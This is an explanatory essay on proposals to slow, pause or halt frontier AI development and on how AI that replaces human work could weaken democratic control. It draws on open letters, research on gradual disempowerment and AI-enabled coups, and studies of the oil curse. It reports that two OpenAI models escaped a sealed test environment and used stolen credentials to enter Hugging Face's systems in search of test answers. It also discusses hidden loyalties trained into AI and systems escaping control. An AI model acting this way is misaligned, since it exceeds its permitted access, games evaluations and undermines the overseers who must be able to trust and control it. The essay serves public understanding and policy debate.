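# The case for halting AI development, and whether slowing it is enough to keep democratic control

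## What is the difference between slowing, pausing and halting AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. In the past few years a growing number of people have argued that it is going too fast or should not be happening at all. At first most of them were academics and activists, but by the autumn of 2026 they included the heads of several of the companies. Some want AI to improve more gradually. Others want development to stop for a fixed time, or until somebody can show that it is safe to continue, and some want to permanently ban certain systems. News reports tend to call all of these positions "slowing down AI", which hides most of the disagreement.

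### How companies build frontier AI

The systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, usually many billions of them. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than an engineer writing them. The network predicts what comes next in text, code and images, and after each error the algorithm shifts the numbers slightly towards the right answer. In a later stage, the network attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The finished product, called a model, can converse, write software and, working as an agent, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its makers did not specify how it behaves in each situation, so they have to test it to find out, and tests miss some behaviour.

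Training uses many thousands of specialised chips, running in data centres for weeks or months. The computing power they supply is called compute. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, says in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be. Proposals to slow or stop AI therefore often focus on chips. Anyone who gets hold of a model's numbers can copy them onto a disk, and research ideas spread easily, but a large data centre costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train, run or research AI.

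Compute is a rough measure of danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same chips, so a compute limit that holds back capability this year may not do so in three years. Companies also use compute to run finished models and test research ideas, and a limit on training runs alone would cover neither.

In four years, AI models went from barely being able to write a sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies, according to Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those companies.

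The two ideas that worry people most are superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then does the same with less and less human involvement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the fear that each generation of AI might build the next one faster than humans could on their own. If these systems are also misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour diverge from what their developers intended, each generation could pass the fault on to the next before anyone caught it.

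AI already does some of the work of building AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Deciding what to build is a separate task, and how far AI can speed up its own development is an open question. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, it may be difficult either to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" or to rule one out in advance. Researchers at Chinese institutions share the concern. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University, warned that AI might soon automate much of AI research.

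### The options

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early attempt to sort the possible responses, Katja Grace (2022) included three things under that heading: slowing progress across the whole field, moving money and people from risky work to other work, and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She added that the halt might be permanent for some systems. Proposals have since become more specific, and the main ones are set out below.

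| Option | What stops | What may continue | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing outright; companies improve capabilities more slowly than they could | Training, release and use of new models, with more time for safety work | As long as capabilities threaten to outrun safeguards | A judgement that safeguards have caught up |
| Pause | Training of models above a set level | Use of existing models, work on smaller ones, safety research | A fixed term, such as six months | The calendar: development resumes by default |
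| Conditional halt | Development of more capable frontier AI | In most versions, existing models, narrow AI and safety research | Open-ended, possibly for ever | Proof that stated exit conditions hold |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Any attempt to build AI far beyond the best humans | Everything below that line, including new frontier models | For ever | Only repeal |
| End to all general-purpose AI development | Work on any new system meant for many kinds of task, large or small | Narrow AI; perhaps existing general-purpose models | For ever | Only repeal |

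A pause and a conditional halt differ mainly in how they end. For the first few months they would look the same from outside, because the same training runs would be stopped. When the six months are up, a pause lapses unless somebody acts to extend it, while a conditional halt continues until somebody shows that the exit condition has been met. A conditional halt therefore shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop development to those who want to resume it.

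The line between pacing and halting is less sharp than it looks in the table. One common way to pace AI is staged regulation, which lets development proceed in steps that each depend on tests or safeguards. A company that fails a test has to stop there until it can pass. Staged regulation amounts to paperwork if the tests are easy, and to a conditional halt if no company can pass them. The difference in practice is that supporters of staged regulation expect most steps to go ahead, with some delay, whereas supporters of a halt think the next step should not happen given what is known now.

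"Halt" also sounds more drastic than most of its advocates intend. Many of them would leave existing models in use and would keep narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins. Even the most sweeping option in the table, an end to all general-purpose development, would let hospitals keep using software that reads scans. Nearly every proposal for a halt targets the next, more capable general-purpose model.

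### From a six-month pause to "Pacing the Frontier"

The public argument grew rapidly in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

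The letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. In its answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market, and that a pause might apply only to training runs above some threshold of computation. As a precedent, it cited the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) in the 1970s, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975, ruled out certain experiments and agreed on how to do the rest safely. The institute conceded that the laws and agencies it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", the length of the proposed pause, but said a pause could at least rally political will.

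The second mismatch in the letter is that a six-month delay does not answer its signers' questions about where AI is going and who should choose. They asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They added that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had researched the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, addressed this gap within days in an article for TIME. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that he had not signed the open letter because it asked for too little. He feared AI smarter than humans, and thought that building it under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought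 making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also thought humanity would not get to learn from a failed first attempt.

He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large chip clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the compute allowed for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Two days later he clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He considered exempting AI trained solely on problems in biology, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. His proposal goes well beyond those that would halt only the next generation of models.

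Yudkowsky's plan is a halt rather than a pause, though he named no formal exit condition. He allowed that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given enough preparation and new science. He also thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, regulators enforcing a ban that applies only at superintelligence would have to stop work short of a line that nobody can locate. The case for a halt does not depend on his forecast of near-certain death. Someone who put the odds far lower, or who worried only about political power, could still object that a six-month pause was too short.

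When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported that the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. None of the leading companies had announced the pause the letter asked for. In September 2025 the institute issued the Statement on Superintelligence, which instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

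In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies took up the subject. According to Axios, Anthropic in June became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

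The signers ask only that the US government back an international push for the technical means and institutions to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, to control the speed of AI research that AI itself carries out. They argue that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then quickly exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option to gain time, they say, but any company or country that slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage.

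*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted to the code-sharing site GitHub on launch day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Support was modest as a share of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count from the first day or so, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and almost nobody from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed.

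The signers wanted the means to arrange a slowdown or pause later, but did not yet ask for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". This allowed people with quite different aims to sign the same text. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, one OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and would fight to ensure that nobody paused for ever. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Both could sign because inspectors who can verify that a rival has slowed down can probably also verify that it has stopped.

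Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found, disliked the wording, particularly the phrase "To realize AI's potential", with which the signers introduce their case for buying time. He thought it treated advanced AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Society would need time to deal with superintelligence, he wrote, but would deal with it "by just not going there".

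The disagreement moved into politics in the autumn. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei (2026) urged the industry, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to slow the rate at which it improves its models. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Musk said they agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Lawmakers replied that they wanted liability laws and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *'Hit the Brakes'*, 2026). In November Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By 1 December safety experts were objecting that his plan would still allow dangerous progress, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently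 and "pause" advanced AI until federal safeguards exist (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). In stricter terms, that pause is a conditional halt.

Amodei and Soares both think that AI is moving too fast, so they must disagree about something other than speed. Suppose that governments paced development perfectly, and it took twenty years instead of two before machines could do nearly all the work, and make most of the decisions, that people do now. If the danger is that safety research, law and public debate don't have time to catch up, the longer wait might remove it. But if citizens have little power over a society that no longer needs their labour or judgement, they would still lose control, only eighteen years later.

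## How could AI that replaces human work and judgement weaken democratic control?

Democratic control is the ability of citizens to direct and correct those who hold power, through elections, law and collective pressure. People who think automation threatens it believe that governments hold elections and obey the results partly because they depend on the people who vote. They think AI could end that dependence, though they do not usually expect anyone to abolish elections.

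### Why governments need their citizens

A modern state depends on its people to pay taxes, do the work that keeps the country rich enough to compete with its neighbours, serve in the army and police, and staff the offices that carry out ministers' decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence explains much of what citizens get from the state. Governments that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and those that needed large, motivated armies had a reason to extend political rights. The paper gives the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

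Citizens have leverage over a government that depends on them, because they can strike, refuse to pay taxes or ignore orders. They usually don't have to, since a government that expects trouble will often give way before it starts. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its secret police, and those people have families and may refuse to fire on a crowd. Clerks and judges have a less visible form of this power, because they decide how a rule applies to a particular person.

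Replacement AI is AI built to take over whole jobs and decisions, as opposed to tools that people direct. It could remove this leverage in roughly the following way:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work, so wages shrink as a share of the economy and the state draws more of its revenue from the companies that own the AI.
2. Governments hand over parts of administration, policing and defence to AI, because it is cheaper and faster and because rival states are doing the same.
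3. Citizens who strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders now cost the government much less than they used to.
4. Surveillance and autonomous weapons make protest easier to predict and suppress.
5. Elections and legal rights may continue, but citizens can no longer enforce them. They last as long as whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself, chooses to respect them.

A government at the last step might still treat its people well, and might even be richer and more generous than any government today. The worry is that if it stopped being generous, citizens would have no way to make it start again.

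Some historical evidence supports the idea that technology changes how many people rulers need. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) cite an ancient example from a paper by MacInnes and colleagues on how new technologies change which kinds of state can compete with their rivals. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and when mass infantry replaced chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. The example suggests that technology can raise or lower the number of people rulers need without anyone intending it.

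### Three accounts of how it could happen

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human planners and soldiers falls behind one that has automated them. Each choice makes sense to whoever makes it, but together these choices remove people from most of the roles in which they used to matter.

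Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people may be better off than ever but lose their influence. Growth is strong, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. This milder outcome is harder to organise against because most of the usual measures of success are improving.

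*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, argues that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a real weakness, because workers who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike for some years, and they might well interrupt the process before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power also brings political power. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. That may be right, but the outcome then depends on a political contest between workers and these companies, and the theory gives no basis for predicting which side would win.

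Drago and Laine describe how AI could lead large organisations to neglect ordinary people. They think these organisations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. If AI brings in the money instead, spending on schools, roads and safety nets no longer pays for itself. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many political scientists believe afflicts countries rich in oil. It would start inside companies, which would at first hire fewer junior staff. Layoffs would then move up through management, and a few firms might end up with no employees.

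A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. Their reply seems too strong for a democracy, where parents can vote for school funding whether or not it is profitable. It is more convincing for a country where votes have already stopped influencing the government.

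*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. A coup has always needed soldiers to follow the plotters and officials to keep the country running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. Replacing them with AI systems that obey one person removes that obstacle. The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI that is loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. A small group could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

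A coup could happen in days, whereas the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe might take decades. A coup would also require much less automation, because the plotters would have to replace only enough of the soldiers and officials who could have stopped them, not teachers or nurses. A country could therefore face this danger while most of its people still had jobs.

### Who ends up with the power

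Under the phrase "loss of democratic control", people often run together three different losses, which need different remedies.

Power may pass to a few people, such as company executives, a president or a general, whose AI does what they want. Making AI more obedient does nothing to prevent this and could make it easier, since a would-be dictator needs obedient systems. Possible safeguards include dividing up access to the strongest models, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and building military AI to refuse illegal orders.

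Power may also pass to the AI systems themselves. This could happen suddenly, if systems with their own goals escaped control, or gradually, as people left more decisions to AI. Research on preventing misalignment directly addresses the sudden case, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough to prevent the gradual one. Every system could carry out its instructions correctly while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want, much as a market can produce pollution that no buyer asked for.

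Finally, citizens may face decisions that nobody can contest. Even if an elected government runs an AI system honestly and the system does exactly what the government asked, a woman who loses her benefits might find no official able to tell her why. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the reasoning behind such decisions may become too complex for people to review, and that reviewers may need AI systems of their own even to try. Citizens would then lose the ability to correct their leaders, even though the same people remained in charge.

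Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how such a dispute can go when people still run the courts. From 2016, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. This method is unreliable for people with irregular work. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Officials had previously checked many such mismatches by hand. The scheme removed most of those checks and left people to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

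In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, found that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme. In November 2019, after Deanna Amato brought a case with the help of legal aid lawyers, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against her was unlawful. It later agreed to repay or cancel debts for more than 400,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as "crude and cruel".

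The courts and an inquiry did correct Robodebt, but slowly and after much harm. It was also an easy case in one respect, because the software did simple arithmetic that a judge could follow in a few minutes. Every step of the correction relied on someone who could oppose the government, whether a tribunal member, a claimant, her lawyers or a judge. The case gives some reason to think that democracies can recover from bad automated decisions, as long as people keep those roles and can understand what the machine did. It cannot show what would happen if AI also advised the tribunal or wrote the rules.

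### What oil wealth suggests

No country has yet automated most of its work, so the best available test of the leverage argument comes from rentier states. Their governments depend little on taxpayers because they live mainly on rents, meaning income from a resource such as oil that takes few workers to produce. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation".

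Researchers have long disputed whether the theory is true. The best-known finding against it comes from Haber and Menaldo (2011), *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Earlier researchers had mostly compared oil states with other states, which can mislead because the two groups may differ in many ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and statistical models that in effect compare each country with itself over time. They found no systematic tendency for oil and other resources to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or felt no effect.

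Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Most of the years since 1800 provide no evidence about oil's effects, because hardly anyone was producing it. No country produced as much as 100 dollars' worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better contracts, and rulers began to receive the money.

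Soon afterwards, oil producers began to fall behind other countries in moving to democracy. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups did so at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The gap is fivefold if only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil income per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 45 countries out of 53, because Haber and Menaldo had not compared oil states with states without oil. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but states without oil did so faster.

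Later work has mostly favoured Andersen and Ross. Lall's 2017 reanalysis, which used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, also found a negative relationship between oil and democracy, but only after the nationalisations. *Declining Oil Production* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries through at least ten years of falling production. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. After fifteen years, democracy scores across the 36 had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is not a fully independent check, since two of the three researchers also wrote the 2014 paper, but it usefully tests the theory in reverse. Governments that lose their oil money should need their citizens again, and they do seem to concede more to them.

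It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The oil research is mainly about whether dictatorships become democracies, and less about whether established democracies collapse, which is what people in Europe or North America would want to know. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the famous example. It had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and an active press before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

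Two differences make AI look more dangerous than oil. A state funded by oil still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could replace those too. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and the workers to staff them. A government funded by AI would have less reason to do so. However, a few governments can own nearly all the oil in their territory, while AI might end up spread among many competing companies and countries, in which case no single ruler would collect the rents.

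The history of oil also suggests a problem with the most popular remedy, which is to tax AI companies heavily and use the money to support everyone else. Oil money did little measurable harm to democracy while private companies kept it, and much more once governments kept it. If AI companies come to earn most of a country's income, a state that taxes them this way will be in the position of an oil government after 1980, with plenty of money and no need for its citizens to earn it. Letting the companies keep the money would not solve the problem, since they would then have the power instead.

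### How far along is it?

The society these accounts describe does not exist in 2026. Rich countries still depend on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through electrification, mass production and computers, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Even at Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, people direct the work, and few employers are as well placed to automate as an AI company.

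That record can support either side. Sceptics can say that people have often predicted the end of work, so far always wrongly. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move on to more complicated ones. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. If AI can also do the more complicated tasks, people may have none left to move on to. Labour's share of income would then be a poor early warning, because it might stay steady for years while AI was still a tool and then fall quickly.

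Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Oil supplies around 30% of state revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI's share of government revenue starts to approach those oil figures, they argue, the intelligence curse has begun. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how well people can still understand new legislation.

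People who take the bad outcome seriously disagree about how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues call it a substantial risk. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes a world in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful event. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

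### Tools and replacements

If the danger comes from replacement, one answer is to build AI that does not replace people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, tries to distinguish such AI from AI that would replace people, using three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of things a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. A person has all three, which is why a company can give an employee a vague problem and leave them to work on it for a month. AI that combined all three at the level of the best humans could take over that employee's job entirely.

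A system with only one of the three properties usually poses few problems. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. A bidding program in an online auction acts by itself but can only bid. Aguirre would allow many such systems, and even fairly general ones under close supervision. He regards systems with two of the properties as more useful and more dangerous. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three, partly by capping compute.

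The distinction makes it possible to oppose replacement without opposing AI, but it has a gap, because whether AI replaces someone also depends on the employer. If software lets one analyst do the work of ten, it is a tool by Aguirre's definition, since a person directs it throughout, yet nine analysts may lose their jobs. Aguirre accepts this in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on remedies at the website Keep The Future Human. He expects fewer jobs to disappear outright if governments keep out the most capable systems, but still thinks huge displacement of labour over a period of years is probable.

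AI tools that still need people to operate them would probably preserve some kinds of workers' leverage over a government better than others. If one analyst with such tools could do the work of ten, a strike by the other nine would achieve nothing. The remaining analyst could still refuse an order, leak a document or testify in court, so the government would still depend on some people's consent. But it would depend on far fewer people, and it could choose them more carefully.

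*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a US coalition issued on 4 March, draws the same contrast between tools and replacements. Its preamble describes a "race to replace", in which AI takes over from people as creators, carers and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", and power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. Its alternative is AI tools that people can trust and control. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Hardin's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) reports that the coalition ratified the text in New Orleans.

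One of the 33 principles repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in September 2025. Others would ban AI that improves itself autonomously or resists shutdown, and would require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in changing work and civic life. The principles would forbid some kinds of system outright, but they do not call for a halt to all development of more capable frontier AI.

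The list of signatories is unusually mixed. It includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The declaration's site lists 908 people and 313 organisations, and Ekō's petition *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* invites the public to add their names. This breadth made the agreement somewhat less precise. The Future of Life Institute's published copy describes the signatories as agreeing with the "spirit" of the principles, so they can still disagree about individual principles.

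The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American trade unions, also supported the spirit of the declaration but added its own statement. It called for stronger collective bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and it warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. The institute's statement comes closest of anything in the declaration and its supplement to the leverage argument, since a union's power comes directly from its members' ability to stop work.

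### Could citizens keep their power without a halt?

Many people who accept that AI may replace a lot of work don't think development has to stop, and would rather give citizens another source of power. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* argues that whether wealth and power concentrate depends on choices about taxation, redistribution, company law and public infrastructure, which governments can change. Aguirre supports several such measures alongside the limits he proposes on AI. He suggests public ownership of large stakes in AI companies, perhaps through a fund that pays dividends to everyone, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

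Drago and Laine also want AI development to continue, but in a different direction. They would protect society against AI-assisted attacks so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. They would also spread AI widely so that ordinary people own and direct it, and strengthen democratic institutions before the pressure on them grows. They favour AI that makes people more productive in the short term, and want everyone to have AI that works for them personally in the longer term.

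The best evidence for this approach is that democracies already look after people who have little economic leverage. Retired people cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Constitutions sometimes protect prisoners and small minorities. If voting is enough to protect pensioners, it might be enough for everyone in an automated economy. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and judges who expect to be old one day and who would resist a government that ignored an election. Nobody knows how well votes protect people when no one has that kind of leverage.

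Kulveit and colleagues object more specifically that redistribution can shift the problem instead of solving it. When citizens live on payments from the state, they depend on the state more than it depends on them. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. They found that both countries had oil and other resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person, and that each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew rapidly and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Omanis lived far better, but people in both countries depended on their ruler's decisions and could not vote him out.

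Ownership would give citizens a stronger claim than welfare does, provided that it gives them a say in how companies are run. A fund that pays dividends makes people richer without giving them that say, but shares with voting rights could let them replace the directors. Courts would still have to enforce those rights against people who may control the most capable AI in the country. Constitutional rules depend on enforcement too. A rule that only humans may command police units would protect citizens much less once a government had dismissed the human officers who could insist on it.

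Competition between countries also makes it harder to keep people in charge of important decisions. Rules that do this put a country at an economic disadvantage if its rivals don't have them, so the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together. They also say that neither they nor anyone else has a complete alternative.

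The leverage argument does not mean that these reforms must fail. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, and a country could in principle do the same with AI. But Norway had its institutions before the oil money arrived, and a government has little reason to limit itself further once it no longer needs the people who want those limits. Citizens would therefore have to win the ownership rights, the human veto over force and the working courts while employers and states still depend on their labour.

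## Why do advocates of a halt say that going slower is not enough?

If citizens have to secure new protections while employers and governments still depend on them, slower AI development should help by giving citizens more time. Most people who want a halt agree, and prefer slow development to fast. But they object that slow development still ends in superintelligence, and they doubt that anyone will know what to do with the extra time.

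No single text contains their whole case, but it has roughly five premises:

1. The danger lies in what companies build, not in how fast they build it.
2. Nobody can predict at which level of capability the danger begins, so a gradual approach can overshoot it.
3. Extra time helps only if somebody has a method that will use it successfully.
4. Stopping gets harder as money, infrastructure and dependence on AI grow.
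5. Citizens who lose their leverage over those in power cannot vote to get it back.

The groups that make these claims have different concerns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly fears human extinction, and its staff have written much of the detailed argument about prediction, method and delay. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, focuses on what the companies are trying to build. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants training of the most powerful models to stop until developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute likewise would lift its proposed ban on superintelligence only with strong public support.

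### Speed and destination

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for MIRI in *The Problem*, argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely be goal-directed and pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's understanding or methods. By this argument, a superintelligence that arrived in 2040 after careful pacing would be as deadly as one that arrived in 2028 if nobody had learned how to control it in the meantime.

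That last condition is a large concession to those who favor slowing down, because it means that the danger depends on how far capability runs ahead of knowledge, and a slowdown could narrow that gap. MIRI does not claim that superintelligence must always be fatal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes postponing it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The researchers object to a slowdown partly because they think the necessary knowledge is much further away than any current slowdown proposal would allow for.

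People who worry about citizens losing leverage can make the stronger claim that going slower is not enough, because neither perfectly obedient AI nor another twenty years of safety research would restore that leverage. For them, the problem is what AI development leads to, at any speed, unless citizens find another source of power before then.

Other dangers depend heavily on speed. If a profession disappears over thirty years, most of its members can retire from it, but if it disappears in three, they lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues themselves give the example of computer security, where defenders may eventually be able to protect all critical systems, but there will probably be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured. Slower progress would give the defenders a better chance.

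ControlAI objects to what the companies intend. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post about AI that improves itself, and some commentators took the posts as calls to pause or slow down. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that Anthropic had only said it would be good for the world to have the option to do so. When CNN asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the industry should slow or pause, he began by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it". ControlAI thinks such statements reassure worried people while the companies keep pursuing superintelligence.

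The charge of vagueness is weaker now that Amodei has plainly called for a slowdown and offered a small one himself, but the charge about the goal still stands. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Casar, promoting the bill to outlaw superintelligence, starts from the opposite position and told Common Dreams, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

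### Driving in fog

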